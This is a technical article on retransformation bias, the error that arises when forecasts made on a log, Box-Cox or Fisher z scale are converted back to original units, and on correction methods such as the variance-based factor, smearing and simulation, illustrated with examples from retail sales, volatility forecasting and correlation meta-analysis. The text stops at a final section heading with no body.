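# Retransformation bias in forecasts, and correcting it by matching observed levels

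## Forecasting on a transformed scale and what a point forecast reports

Retransformation bias is the error that comes from modelling a quantity on one scale, such as its logarithm, and converting the forecast back to ordinary units without a correction. The converted forecast is often a decent forecast of the median but usually differs from the mean, which makes the bias easy to overlook. If a retailer forecasts log sales for a hundred shops and exponentiates the results, actual sales may exceed the forecasts about half the time, so the retailer may not notice the bias until it adds up the forecasts and finds that the total is too low.

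The transformed scale is the scale on which the forecaster fits the model, and the original scale is that of the data. Back-transformation means converting a forecast from the transformed scale to the original scale with the inverse of the transformation. The naive forecast is a back-transformed point forecast with no correction. The conditional mean is the expected value of the quantity given what the forecaster knows when making the forecast. Retransformation bias is the difference between the naive forecast and the conditional mean on the original scale.

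### Why forecasters transform data

Many standard forecasting models work best when errors are symmetric and about the same size at every level of the series, and when any real number is a possible outcome. Many series, such as sales and insurance claims, meet none of these conditions. They cannot fall below zero, they tend to be right-skewed, with many modest values and a few very large ones, and they often vary more when they are high. Taking logarithms helps with all three problems. Equal distances on the log scale are equal percentage changes, so a move from 100 to 110 is as large as a move from 1,000 to 1,100, and the exponential function that converts a forecast back can only return a positive number.

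The table lists the transformations that matter here, with "log" meaning the natural logarithm.

| Transformation | Definition | Inverse | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | w = log y | y = exp(w) | positive |
| Square root | w = √y | y = w² | zero or positive |
| Box-Cox, λ ≠ 0 | w = (y^λ − 1)/λ | y = (λw + 1)^(1/λ) | positive |
| Box-Cox, λ = 0 | w = log y | y = exp(w) | positive |
| Scaled logit | w = log((y − a)/(b − y)) | y = (a + b·exp(w))/(1 + exp(w)) | between a and b |
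| Fisher z | z = artanh(r) = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)) | r = tanh(z) | correlations between −1 and 1 |

The Box-Cox family contains the logarithm and, up to a shift and a change of units, the square root (λ = ½). With λ = 1, it only shifts the data. The forecaster chooses λ so that the swings are about the same size throughout the series. For Australian monthly electricity demand, the textbook section *Transformations and adjustments* uses λ = 0.30, an automatic routine gives 0.265, and any value between 0 and 0.5 gives similar results. If the series contains zeros, the logarithm is undefined there, and O'Hara-Wild's *Forecasting with transformations* gives the common workaround of modelling log(y + 1).

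Fisher's z does for correlations what the logarithm does for positive data. Sample correlations close to 1 or −1 have a very skewed distribution because the nearby bound limits errors in one direction. For pairs of normally distributed variables, z is approximately normal, and its standard deviation, about 1/√(N − 3) for N independent pairs, hardly depends on the true correlation. The transformation barely changes correlations near zero (0.10 stays 0.10) but stretches those near 1 or −1 (0.90 becomes 1.47 and 0.99 becomes 2.65). Fisher's z is half the scaled logit with bounds −1 and 1.

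Transforming the data does not guarantee a better forecast. *Transformations and adjustments* warns that a transformation is often unnecessary, and that it may barely change the forecasts while greatly changing the prediction intervals. *Likelihood-Based Ergodicity Transformations in Time Series Analysis* (2026) compared several specifications on macroeconomic series, and Box-Cox had the largest errors overall by both the mean and the median across series.

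### One number from a whole distribution

A point forecast summarizes the distribution of possible outcomes with a single numerical feature, such as its mean, median or 90th percentile. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that it makes no sense to request a point forecast without naming either the feature or the loss, the formula that scores the forecast against the outcome.

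In his simulation, the quantity to forecast is a volatile asset value whose conditional mean changes daily and averages 1 in the long run. A "statistician" knows the conditional mean and forecasts it every day, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has a much lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97). The pessimist has no skill, but the distribution is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean, and absolute error is lowest at the median. A forecaster who knows as much as the statistician but issues the median has an absolute error of 0.86, lower than both.

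The reason takes a line or two of algebra. Write y for the outcome, f for the forecast and m for the conditional mean. Expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(y − f)²] = Var(y) + (m − f)²

The forecaster controls only the second part, which is zero at f = m. For absolute error, raising f by a tiny amount reduces the error by that amount when y is above f and increases it by the same amount when y is below. Raising f therefore lowers the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above f than below it, which holds until f reaches the median.

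### Realized variance and QLIKE

Much of the evidence on retransformation bias comes from finance, where the quantity of interest is the variance of an asset's returns. Analysts cannot observe this variance directly, so they estimate it by dividing the trading day into short intervals (78 for five-minute returns on the New York Stock Exchange) and adding up the squared returns. The sum is the day's realized variance, and its square root is realized volatility. For each pair of assets, analysts multiply the two returns in each interval and add up the products to get the realized covariance. Each day's realized covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. It must be positive definite, meaning that every portfolio of the assets must have a positive variance. Barthel, Czado and Okhrin (2018), in *A partial correlation vine based approach for modeling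 and forecasting multivariate volatility*, note that forecasting the entries separately does not guarantee this, so analysts often transform the matrix before modelling it.

Realized variance suits the log scale because it is always positive and strongly right-skewed, and taking logs reduces the influence of extreme days. *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* (2026) gives these reasons for using logs. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, reports an average daily realized variance of 2.51 for 40 US stocks, in units of one ten-thousandth, against a median of 1.51. For gold futures, the average is 3.63 and the median is 0.66. These figures pool calm years with crises. The distribution for tomorrow, given what happened up to today, is normally narrower, so its mean and median should be closer together.

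Volatility forecasters mostly score themselves with a loss called QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood:

QLIKE = y/f − log(y/f) − 1

Here y is the realized variance and f the variance forecast. The loss is zero when they agree. If y is 1, a forecast of 0.5 costs 0.31 and a forecast of 1.5 costs 0.07, so a forecast that is too low costs far more than one that is too high by the same amount. One might guess that QLIKE therefore favours forecasts above the mean. It doesn't. Taking expectations gives

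E[QLIKE] = m/f + log f − E[log y] − 1

Only the first two terms depend on f, and their derivative is (f − m)/f². This is negative when f is below m and positive when f is above it, so expected QLIKE is lowest at f = m, the conditional mean of the variance. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution except that m and E[log y] are finite. Gneiting presents the general theorem, which he credits to Savage, that under mild conditions the losses that are lowest at the mean are those of the form φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f) with φ convex. Setting φ(y) = y² gives squared error, and φ(y) = −log y gives QLIKE.

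These two losses also dominate the volatility literature because they can rank forecasts correctly even when the true variance is measured with noise. Realized variance is a noisy measurement, and under other losses the noise can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, worked out which losses preserve the ranking as long as the measurement is right on average. Of nine losses in common use, only squared error on the variance and QLIKE do. Squared error on the standard deviation does not. If the measurement is a single squared daily return and returns are normal, the forecast that minimizes this loss on average is 0.64 times the true variance. With 78 five-minute returns, the figure rises to 0.99 if volatility is constant within the day, as Patton assumes. A square root in the loss can therefore shift the forecast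 target in the same way as a square root in the model.

### The median survives back-transformation and the mean does not

Suppose next month's sales will be 50, 100 or 200 units, each with probability one third. Each value is double the one before, so the three outcomes are equally spaced on the log scale, where their mean and median are both log 100. The naive forecast is exp(log 100) = 100, which is the median of sales but is below the mean of 350/3, or about 116.7.

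| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (naive forecast, median) | 4,167 | 50.0 | 0.167 |
| 116.7 (mean) | 3,889 | 55.6 | 0.154 |

The exponential function preserves the order of outcomes, so the median remains the median. The mean also depends on the distances between outcomes, and the function stretches the distance between 100 and 200 more than the distance between 50 and 100. Andersson and Karlis (2025), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Vector AutoRegressive To Anything (VARTA) model*, state more generally that a monotone back-transformation gives correct quantiles, and therefore correct prediction intervals, but gives the correct mean only if the transformation is linear. The size and direction of the error in the mean depend on the curvature of the inverse function and the spread of the forecast distribution.

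A regression fitted by least squares to log data estimates the mean of the logs, so the naive forecast is a median only when the mean and median of the logs are equal. This is true when the distribution on the log scale is symmetric, and otherwise only by coincidence. Hyndsight's *The forecast mean after back-transformation* states the symmetry assumption explicitly. If the top outcome in the example is 400 instead of 200, the median is still 100 and the mean rises to 183, but the naive forecast is 126, the geometric mean of the three outcomes.

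### When the mean is necessary and when the median will do

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whatever the shapes of the distributions and however closely the parts move together. This is not generally true of medians. If two independent regions each have the 50-100-200 distribution, their medians sum to 200, but the median of total sales is 250 and the mean is 233. A national forecast made by adding regional medians therefore doesn't correspond to any obvious feature of national sales.

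So anyone who adds forecasts together, as in budgeting, needs means. Insurers need them because they hold reserves against the total of many claims. The neural networks in *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* (2026) are trained on log claim amounts, and transforming their output directly back to dollars gives a median, which the paper corrects to get a mean. Forecast reconciliation, which adjusts regional and national forecasts until they agree, also requires means in theory. MinT, a common reconciliation method, assumes that the input forecasts are unbiased. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) shows that reconciling proportions on the logit scale and converting them back introduces a bias, which conflicts with that assumption.

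Portfolio variance is also a weighted sum. With half the money in each of two assets, it equals a quarter of each asset's variance plus half their covariance. The expected portfolio variance is therefore the same weighted sum of the expected entries of the covariance matrix. If an analyst fills in the matrix with medians instead, the sum may not equal the expected portfolio variance.

The median is suitable when the forecast is used on its own and the loss per unit of error is the same in either direction, or when the user wants a figure that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Some decisions call for neither the median nor the mean. For example, a shop that loses more from an empty shelf than from a leftover unit needs a higher quantile, and back-transformation preserves quantiles.

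Software packages differ in whether they return means or medians by default. The R package fable adjusts its back-transformed forecasts to give means. Hyndman and O'Hara-Wild say in *BoxCox*, a manual page for the older R package forecast, that ordinary back-transformation gives medians and that the user must set biasadj=TRUE to get means. SAS's *The ESM Procedure* documents a default of means, which the user can change to medians.

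## How back-transforming a forecast produces bias

In the example of sales of 50, 100 or 200 units, the mean was above the naive forecast because the exponential function turns an upward error on the log scale into a larger error in units than a downward error of the same size.

To put this generally, let Z be the outcome on the transformed scale, with mean m and variance v given what the forecaster knows, and let g be the inverse transformation. The naive forecast is g(m) and the conditional mean is E[g(Z)]. Jensen's inequality says that if g is convex, meaning that its graph bends upward, then

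E[g(Z)] ≥ g(m)

The two sides are equal only if there is no uncertainty or g is a straight line over the range of possible outcomes. If g is concave, meaning its graph bends downward, the inequality reverses. The inverses of the logarithm and the square root are convex where the data lie, so naive forecasts from these transformations are too low. *TranSUN* (2025), a paper on regression models for recommender systems, makes the same point about log(y + 1).

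### A formula for direction and size

Jensen's inequality gives the sign of the bias but not its size. For that, expand g around m and keep the terms up to the square:

g(Z) ≈ g(m) + g′(m)(Z − m) + ½g″(m)(Z − m)²

Now take expectations. The middle term drops out because Z − m averages zero, and the average of (Z − m)² is v, which leaves

E[g(Z)] ≈ g(m) + ½g″(m)·v

The retransformation bias, naive forecast minus conditional mean, is about −½g″(m)·v. Hyndsight uses the same approximation to derive its adjusted forecasts for the Box-Cox and scaled logit transformations. The slope g′ does not appear in the formula, so a steep but straight function produces no bias. Since v is a squared error, halving the typical forecast error cuts the bias to about a quarter. More data help only as far as they reduce v. Even a forecaster who knew the true model exactly could not predict next month's shock, so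 the naive forecast would still be biased.

The approximation ignores higher-order terms, so it works best when the curvature of g changes little over the plausible outcomes.

### Logarithms, square roots and other powers

For logs, g is the exponential function, which is its own second derivative, so the conditional mean is roughly exp(m)·(1 + v/2). If the errors are normal there is an exact answer:

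E[exp(Z)] = exp(m + v/2)

If z is normal with mean m and variance v, the mean of exp(z) is the integral of exp(z) times the normal density. Completing the square in the exponent turns this product into exp(m + v/2) times another normal density, centred on m + v. That density integrates to one, so the mean is exp(m + v/2). The naive forecast, exp(m), is exp(−v/2) times this mean, so for a given v it is too low by the same percentage whether sales are 10 or 10,000.

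The two versions barely differ when v is small. At v = 0.22, the exact ratio of mean to naive forecast is 1.116 and the approximation gives 1.110. At v = 1, they are 1.65 and 1.50. Neither is exact without normality. In the earlier example of sales of 50, 100 or 200 units, v is 0.32 and the true mean is 116.7. The normal formula gives 117.4 and the approximation gives 116.0.

The square root is simpler. Its inverse is g(z) = z², whose second derivative is always 2 and whose higher derivatives are zero, so nothing is left out:

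E[Z²] = m² + v

This is the definition of variance rearranged, so it holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The naive forecast is too low by v, a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage. With v = 1, a naive forecast of 100 should be 101, an error of 1 percent, but a naive forecast of 4 should be 5, an error of 20 percent.

Other Box-Cox powers between 0 and 1 also give a percentage bias that shrinks as the level rises. Hyndsight's formula implies that the mean exceeds the naive forecast f by a fraction of about v(1 − λ)/(2f^(2λ)). At λ = 1 the fraction is zero, and above 1 it is negative, so the naive forecast is too high. Pankratz and Dudley (1987), in *Forecasts of power‐transformed series*, calculated the relative bias for a wide range of powers under normal errors and found that it varies widely with the characteristics of the data. This is consistent with the formula,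 in which the bias depends on the power, the error variance and the level of the series.

### Fisher z and other bounded transformations

The function tanh, which turns a Fisher z back into a correlation, is S-shaped. It bends downward for positive values and upward for negative ones. Writing r = tanh(m) for the naive forecast, its slope is 1 − r² and its second derivative is −2r(1 − r²), so

E[tanh(Z)] ≈ r − v·r(1 − r²)

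The naive forecast is too high for a positive correlation and too low for a negative one, so it exaggerates the strength of the relationship in both cases. This happens because a correlation must lie between -1 and 1. Near 1, an upward error in z raises the correlation less than an equal downward error lowers it.

The bias, v·r(1 − r²), is zero at r = 0, where tanh has no curvature, and approaches zero as r approaches 1, where tanh is so flat that errors in z hardly change the correlation. It peaks at 0.385v when r = 0.577, where the derivative of r − r³, 1 − 3r², is zero. As a share of the correlation, the bias is about v(1 − r²), which is largest for weak correlations.

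The scaled logit behaves similarly. Its inverse bends upward below the midpoint of the two bounds and downward above it, so naive forecasts lie too close to the nearer bound. A forecast at exactly the midpoint with symmetric errors has no bias, which is an exception to the conclusion in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* that the inverse logit produces a bias whenever the variance is above zero.

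### How large the bias is for variances and correlations

Barthel and colleagues forecast the log variances and Fisher z correlations of six US stocks one day ahead, over 1,632 days ending in July 2008. For realistic error sizes under both transformations, the table uses the errors of their basic HAR model, which regresses each series on its latest value and its weekly and monthly averages. Squaring a root mean squared error gives an approximate v, and the formulas above then give the bias of a naive forecast with such errors. The log rows assume normal errors.

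| Series | Average correlation | Root mean squared error, transformed scale | Implied bias of the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express variance | – | 0.471 | 10.5% too low |
| IBM variance | – | 0.432 | 8.9% too low |
| American Express–Citigroup correlation | 0.456 | 0.157 | 0.009 too high (2.0%) |
| Citigroup–JPMorgan correlation | 0.547 | 0.162 | 0.010 too high (1.9%) |

In percentage terms, the variance forecasts have about five times the bias of the correlation forecasts. The size of the errors accounts for all of this. The log variance of American Express has nine times the error variance of its Fisher z correlation with Citigroup, and for equal error variances the correlation would have the larger percentage bias. The correlation figures are also close to the worst case, since 0.456 and 0.547 are not far from the peak at 0.577. With an error of 0.157, no correlation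 could have a bias above 0.0095. (The final forecasts of Barthel and colleagues are not naive in this sense, because they average many simulated outcomes.)

The bias also depends on which quantity the forecaster wants. Log volatility is half of log variance, so its error variance is a quarter as large, and a naive volatility forecast for American Express would be only 2.7 percent too low. Taking the square root of a correct variance forecast would give a forecast of mean volatility that is about 2.8 percent too high, because the square root is concave. Harris and Guermat (2006), in *Bias in the estimation of non‐linear transformations of the integrated variance*, studied this reverse case for three exchange rates using GARCH, a standard model that forecasts the variance directly from past returns. Even when such forecasts are right on average, non-linear functions of them are not, and Harris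 and Guermat estimate that the bias can be substantial. The bias depends on the curvature of the function and on how much both the forecast variance and the actual variance fluctuate.

### Evidence from averaging correlations

Psychologists and other researchers who combine correlations from several samples have long debated a version of the Fisher z bias. One method averages the sample correlations directly, which estimates E[tanh(Z)]. The other converts each correlation to Fisher z, averages the z values and converts the result back, which gives tanh(E[Z]) when there are many samples. The difference between the two results is therefore the retransformation bias, and simulations of the two methods test the formula.

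Gorsuch and Lehmann (2010) ran such a simulation in *Correlation Coefficients*, drawing 5,000 samples of normal data for each combination of true correlation and sample size. The last column of the table gives the value of the second-order formula, r(1 − r²)/(N − 3), which uses the sampling variance of Fisher z.

| True correlation | Pairs per sample (N) | Error of direct average | Error of Fisher z average | Gap | Gap from the formula |
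|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | −0.004 | +0.006 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 20 | −0.010 | +0.012 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.8 | 20 | −0.009 | +0.007 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 50 | −0.006 | +0.002 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 100 | −0.003 | +0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The formula predicts the gap to within about 0.001 in every row. It does not show which average is closer to the truth, because the direct average is also biased. Sample correlations are too close to zero on average, by about ρ(1 − ρ²)/(2N), where ρ is the true correlation. Zimmerman, Zumbo and Williams (2003), in *Bias in Estimation and Hypothesis Testing of Correlation*, confirmed Fisher's formula for this error with up to 100,000 simulated samples per case, and noted that the error is largest when ρ is 0.577. The error is half the Fisher z gap at every value of ρ, so going through Fisher z moves the average from slightly too low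 to slightly too high, by about the same amount.

Researchers have disagreed about whether it is better to average correlations directly or use Fisher z. *Synthesizing Correlations with Computational Likelihood Approach* (2017) states that the upward bias from Fisher z is usually larger than the downward bias of untransformed correlations. Corey, Dunlap and Burke (1998), in *Averaging Correlations*, found that the Fisher z average was generally less biased in their simulations, although analytical formulas favoured the direct average. They concluded that the formulas predict poorly when only a few correlations are averaged.

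Jensen's inequality can explain the discrepancy. An average of k values of z still fluctuates, with a variance of about 1/(kN), and converting a fluctuating number with tanh lowers its expected size. Allowing for this, the error of the Fisher z average is roughly

(½ − 1/k)·ρ(1 − ρ²)/N

With k = 1, this error is the downward error of a single sample correlation. It is zero at k = 2, and as k grows it approaches the error of the direct average with the sign reversed. So to this order of approximation, the Fisher z average is less biased than the direct average for any finite number of correlations above one, but the advantage shrinks toward zero as the number grows. Gorsuch and Lehmann mention that Strube suggested the same in 1988.

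In practice, the choice rarely matters for large samples. *Do methods matter in the meta-analysis of partial correlation coefficients?* (Stanley, Cala and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses 172 economic meta-analyses containing 63,730 partial correlations (correlations that hold other variables fixed). Small-sample biases were negligible, and converting to Fisher z and back did not reduce them. The main small-sample bias it examines arises because standard weighting schemes give more weight to estimates that happen to be large, rather than from retransformation. But retransformation bias from sampling noise must be tiny in such data too. With a median partial correlation of about 0.06 and typical samples of several hundred observations or more, it is below 0.001.

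These results do not carry over directly to forecasting, for two reasons. First, the researcher who averages samples wants the fixed true correlation, which lies about halfway between the two averages, but the forecaster in the earlier examples wants the mean of the correlation that analysts will measure tomorrow. That mean is E[tanh(Z)] itself, so the whole gap counts as error. Second, in the averaging problem, v shrinks towards zero as samples grow, but a forecaster's v also includes real day-to-day changes in the correlation. The error of 0.157 in the American Express–Citigroup forecasts is as large as the sampling error from about 44 pairs, although each day provides 78 five-minute returns. If those returns were independent and normal, sampling noise would account for only about half of the error variance.

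Hafdahl (2009), in *Improved Fisher z estimators for univariate random‐effects meta‐analysis of correlations*, covers a case closer to forecasting, where the true correlation varies between studies. There, too, part of the variance remains however large the samples are. Hafdahl shows that converting the mean z back to a correlation can give a value different from the mean correlation, and proposes averaging tanh over the distribution of z instead.

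### Growth with the forecast horizon

The bias usually grows with the forecast horizon because forecast errors do. How far it grows depends on whether shocks to the transformed series die out.

Take a series of monthly log sales that returns to a fixed norm. Each month's deviation from the norm is φ times the previous month's deviation plus a new shock with variance s². The error variance h months ahead is

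v(h) = s²(1 − φ^(2h))/(1 − φ²)

which levels off at s²/(1 − φ²). If log sales follow a random walk instead, every shock is permanent and v(h) = h·s², which has no ceiling. The table compares the two for normal shocks with a standard deviation of 0.1 and φ = 0.9.

| Months ahead | Stationary: v | Naive forecast too low by | Random walk: v | Naive forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.5% | 0.010 | 0.5% |
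| 12 | 0.048 | 2.4% | 0.120 | 5.8% |
| 60 | 0.053 | 2.6% | 0.600 | 25.9% |

Adding a constant growth rate to the random walk changes the forecasts but not the percentages. A trend by itself does not make the bias grow without limit. If the series keeps returning to a fixed trend line, the bias stays bounded, as it does for a stationary series. If the growth rate itself follows a random walk, v eventually rises with the cube of the horizon.

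Volatility is persistent but tends to return to its usual level, so the forecast bias should stop growing as the horizon lengthens, though possibly only after it has become large. Barthel and colleagues also tried forecasting each series using only its average over the previous two years, which is roughly equivalent to a very long-range forecast. For the log variance of American Express, the root mean squared error was 1.04, against 0.47 for the one-day model. With normal errors, that would make a naive forecast 42 percent too low. This probably overstates the ceiling on the bias, because part of the error comes from shifts in the level of volatility between the two-year window and the month being forecast. For the American Express–Citigroup correlation, switching from the one-day model to the two-year average raises the error from 0.157 to 0.218 and the bias from 0.009 to only 0.017.

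An allowance based on the one-day error is therefore too small at longer horizons. Brini forecasts log volatility up to 22 days ahead and, for the ARMA and ARFIMA models, applies the one-day error variance at every horizon. In the stationary process above, with φ = 0.9, the error variance 22 steps ahead is 5.2 times the one-step variance. Brini's Log-HAR model, a HAR regression for log volatility, instead adjusts each day's forecast upward and feeds the adjusted value into the next day's forecast. In the same process, this would make the total adjustment on the log scale about 1.7 times as large as necessary after 22 steps.

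### Changes over time

The bias also changes when the error variance does. If the standard deviation of log errors is 0.4 in calm markets and 0.7 in a crisis, a naive variance forecast is 7.7 percent too low in calm markets and 21.7 percent too low in the crisis. The error variance does cluster this way in volatility data. Barthel and colleagues found that the most accurate model for log variances usually let the error variance change from day to day, although the gain in accuracy was slight. For Fisher z, the bias can change even when the error variance is constant, because it depends on the level of the correlation.

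An average of past errors can only partly follow these changes. In *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*, Appiah, Trindade and Rachev (2026) forecast the variance of 21 funds and stocks over the next five days, and updated their adjustment daily from up to 504 past log errors. They point out that this does not guarantee a conditional mean. Early in a crisis, for example, most of the 504 errors come from calmer days.

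### Telling it apart from other forecast errors

Retransformation bias can occur even when forecasts are right on average on the transformed scale. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022) gives an example from product sales at Amazon. When log models were fitted to past data, their errors averaged close to zero in log units, but the exponentiated predictions were clearly too low on average.

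A wrong model or a shift in the data has a different signature. If the model misses a price cut or a new competitor, the errors no longer average zero on the transformed scale. Suppose that log outcomes exceed log forecasts by b on average. With normal errors, the conditional mean is then

naive forecast × exp(b + v/2)

Here b measures the error of the model and v/2 measures the effect of back-transformation. Only their sum can be observed on the original scale. If outcomes average 12 percent above the naive forecasts, the cause could be v = 0.22 with no model error, or a shift in demand with v near zero. The two effects can also cancel. A recession that pushes log sales 0.11 below forecast would offset v = 0.22, and the naive forecasts would look unbiased until the recession ended.

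The Amazon results may reflect such offsetting errors. In one region, log models under-forecast sales six weeks ahead for all four combinations of product and model. Versions trained directly on sales, which involve no back-transformation, over-forecast in three of the four cases. More notes that several sources of bias can add up to no net bias, even though the transformation bias is still there.

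A forecaster can separate the two by averaging the errors on the transformed scale, using forecasts of new data. Errors on the data used for fitting can't be used to estimate b, because least squares with an intercept makes them average zero. Even with new data, this may take a long time. Errors at long horizons are often so persistent that a few months of forecasts may contain only one or two independent errors, whose average can be far from zero by chance.

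## Corrections computed from the error distribution

The conditional mean depends on the whole distribution of the error on the transformed scale, so a correction requires a description of it. A forecaster can assume the distribution's shape and estimate its variance, or treat past residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted model) as a sample from it. In the table, m is the point forecast on the transformed scale, g is the inverse transformation, f = g(m) is the naive forecast and v is the error variance.

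| Correction | Corrected forecast | Inputs besides the forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based (logs) | f·exp(s²/2) | estimated error variance s² | normal errors |
| Box-Cox approximation | f + ½v(1 − λ)f^(1 − 2λ) | λ and an estimate of v | modest uncertainty |
| Smearing | average of g(m + e) over past residuals e | the residuals | same error distribution every time |
| Simulation | average of g over simulated outcomes | a full model of the errors | the model is right |

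### The variance-based correction

To correct a forecast of next month's log sales, the forecaster averages the squared residuals to get s² and multiplies the exponentiated forecast by exp(s²/2). If the exponentiated forecast is 100 units and s² is 0.16, the factor is 1.083 and the corrected forecast is 108.3 units. The factor is exact if the errors are normal and s² equals the true error variance. For a forecast several months ahead, s² must be the error variance at that horizon.

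Forecasting researchers trace this correction to Granger and Newbold's *Forecasting Transformed Series* (1976). According to Haywood's *On log-transformations, vector autoregressions and empirical evidence* (2000), Granger and Newbold derived optimal forecasts for transformed series, both stationary and integrated (those whose changes are stationary, such as a random walk). They also worked out how much accuracy the naive forecast loses. Their theory assumes the model's parameters are known.

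Ariño and Franses (1996), in *Forecasting the Levels of Vector Autoregressive Log-Transformed Time Series*, extended the correction to vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on recent values of every variable in the system. They computed the error variance by a recursion over the forecast horizon. Bårdsen and Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Levels of log Variables in Vector Autoregressions*, give a more compact version. Let x be the vector of logged variables, with

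x(t) = ν + A₁x(t − 1) + … + A_p x(t − p) + u(t)

where the shocks u are normal with covariance matrix Σ. The matrix Φ_i describes how a shock affects the system i periods later. It starts from Φ₀ = I, the identity matrix, and follows the recursion

Φ_i = Φ_(i−1)A₁ + Φ_(i−2)A₂ + … + Φ_(i−p)A_p

with Φ equal to zero for negative subscripts. The covariance matrix of the forecast errors h periods ahead is then

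Σ(h) = Σ + Φ₁ΣΦ₁′ + … + Φ_(h−1)ΣΦ_(h−1)′

The corrected forecast of variable k is its naive forecast times exp(½σ_kk(h)), where σ_kk(h) is the kth diagonal entry of Σ(h). The off-diagonal entries matter for forecasts of a product or ratio of variables, whose log is a weighted sum c′x. The correction factor for the product or ratio is exp(½c′Σ(h)c). For a ratio, c has a 1 for the numerator and a −1 for the denominator, so a positive covariance between the two errors makes the correction smaller.

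In Ariño and Franses's example, the quarterly shocks have a variance of 0.0026 for log US investment and 0.0001 for log US gross national product (GNP). One quarter ahead, the formula raises the investment forecast by 0.13 percent and the GNP forecast by 0.005 percent.

### Box-Cox corrections

For other Box-Cox powers, the forecaster puts λ and the estimated error variance into the second-order formula in the table. Because the percentage bias varies with the level, each forecast needs its own correction.

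The formula is the beginning of a longer series. Titova (2019), in *Using Asymmetric Loss Functions in Time Series Econometrics*, gives the whole series for errors that are approximately normal. Its kth term is

v^k/(2^k·k!) · f^(1 − 2kλ) · (1 − λ)(1 − 2λ)…(1 − (2k − 1)λ)

Titova considers exact corrections of this kind hardly tractable and recommends bootstrap methods, which simulate outcomes by resampling past residuals. But the first term alone can be very accurate. With λ = ¼, a naive forecast of 100 and v = 1.6 (a typical error of about 40 units), the first term gives a mean of 106.00, and the full series, which stops after two terms, gives 106.03.

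### Smearing

Duan proposed the smearing estimate in 1983 for regressions on a transformed scale. To compute it, the forecaster adds each past residual to the new forecast on the transformed scale, converts each sum back to the original scale, and averages the results. R Documentation's *transace {Hmisc}* describes a statistical package that does this even when it estimates the transformation from the data and has no formula for it.

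When a model forecasts the log of a quantity, exp(m + e) equals exp(m) times exp(e), where m is the forecast on the log scale and e is a residual. Smearing therefore multiplies the naive forecast, exp(m), by the average of exp(e). When the model forecasts the square root instead and the residuals average zero, smearing adds the average squared residual to the naive forecast, m², which reproduces the exact formula for the mean.

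Duan describes smearing as a "low-premium insurance policy" against a wrong assumption about the distribution. The premium is the extra sampling noise when the errors are normal. In a large-sample calculation for a log regression, the standard error of the smearing factor is about 5 percent higher than that of the variance-based factor at v = 0.3 and about 20 percent higher at v = 1. In Duan's example of predicting medical spending, smearing could outperform methods that assume a distribution even when the assumption was nearly right.

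Smearing does not correct for error distributions that differ between forecasts. Ai and Norton (2000) warn that ignoring such differences in variance can bias the converted mean substantially. Suppose a retailer's log errors are normal, with a variance of 0.1 for half of its products and 0.5 for the other half. Pooling the residuals gives a smearing factor of about 1.17, but the correct factors are 1.05 and 1.28. The retailer would over-forecast the stable products by 11 percent and under-forecast the volatile ones by 9 percent. The variance-based correction has the same problem if s² comes from the pooled residuals. In both cases, the retailer can solve it by computing the correction separately for each group.

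### An example with skewed residuals

Suppose a wholesaler forecasts daily log sales and has ten residuals. Nine are −0.2, and one is 1.8, from a day when a large customer placed an order. The residuals average zero, and their variance is 0.36.

The variance-based factor is exp(0.18) = 1.197. The smearing factor is

(9·exp(−0.2) + exp(1.8))/10 = 1.342

For a naive forecast of 100 units, the variance-based forecast is 119.7 and the smearing forecast is 134.2. If the signs of the residuals are reversed, so that nine are 0.2 and one is −1.8, the variance is still 0.36, so the variance-based forecast remains 119.7. The smearing forecast falls to 111.6.

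| Residuals | Variance | Variance-based forecast | Smearing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of −0.2, one of 1.8 | 0.36 | 119.7 | 134.2 |
| Nine of 0.2, one of −1.8 | 0.36 | 119.7 | 111.6 |

An expansion of the log of the mean of exp(e) explains the gap:

log E[exp(e)] ≈ v/2 + (skewness)·v^(3/2)/6 + (excess kurtosis)·v²/24

The variance-based correction keeps only the first term. The skewness of the first set of residuals is 2.7, which adds almost 0.1 to the log of the factor.

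If large orders arrive on one day in ten, smearing gives the right mean. But the wholesaler has only one large order in the data, and it supplies 45 percent of the smearing factor. At that rate, ten days would contain no large order about 35 percent of the time, and then neither method would produce a correction. Smearing would be clearly preferable with a thousand residuals, but I would not trust either number very far with only ten.

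### Simulating outcomes and averaging them

Simulation works for any transformation and any horizon. Andersson and Karlis describe the steps for a vector autoregression on a transformed scale. The forecaster draws a random shock for the next period, adds it to the model's forecast, and uses the result to forecast the following period, continuing until the target date. The forecaster then converts the simulated value back to the original scale. Repeating the whole simulation many times gives a sample from the forecast distribution, and the sample average estimates the conditional mean.

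The shocks can come from a normal distribution or from past residuals. With resampled residuals and a horizon of one period, the average approaches the smearing estimate as the number of draws grows. At longer horizons, simulation also accounts for how shocks accumulate. The same draws can give the mean of a total or a ratio if the forecaster simulates the variables jointly.

The number of draws matters most when the bias is small. With normal log errors and v = 0.01, the naive forecast is 0.5 percent too low, and an average of 1,000 draws has a standard error of 0.3 percent. With 10,000 draws, the standard error falls to 0.1 percent. More draws do not help if the model is wrong. Simulations that hold the estimated coefficients fixed also ignore the uncertainty about them.

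### Why a correct formula can lose to the naive forecast

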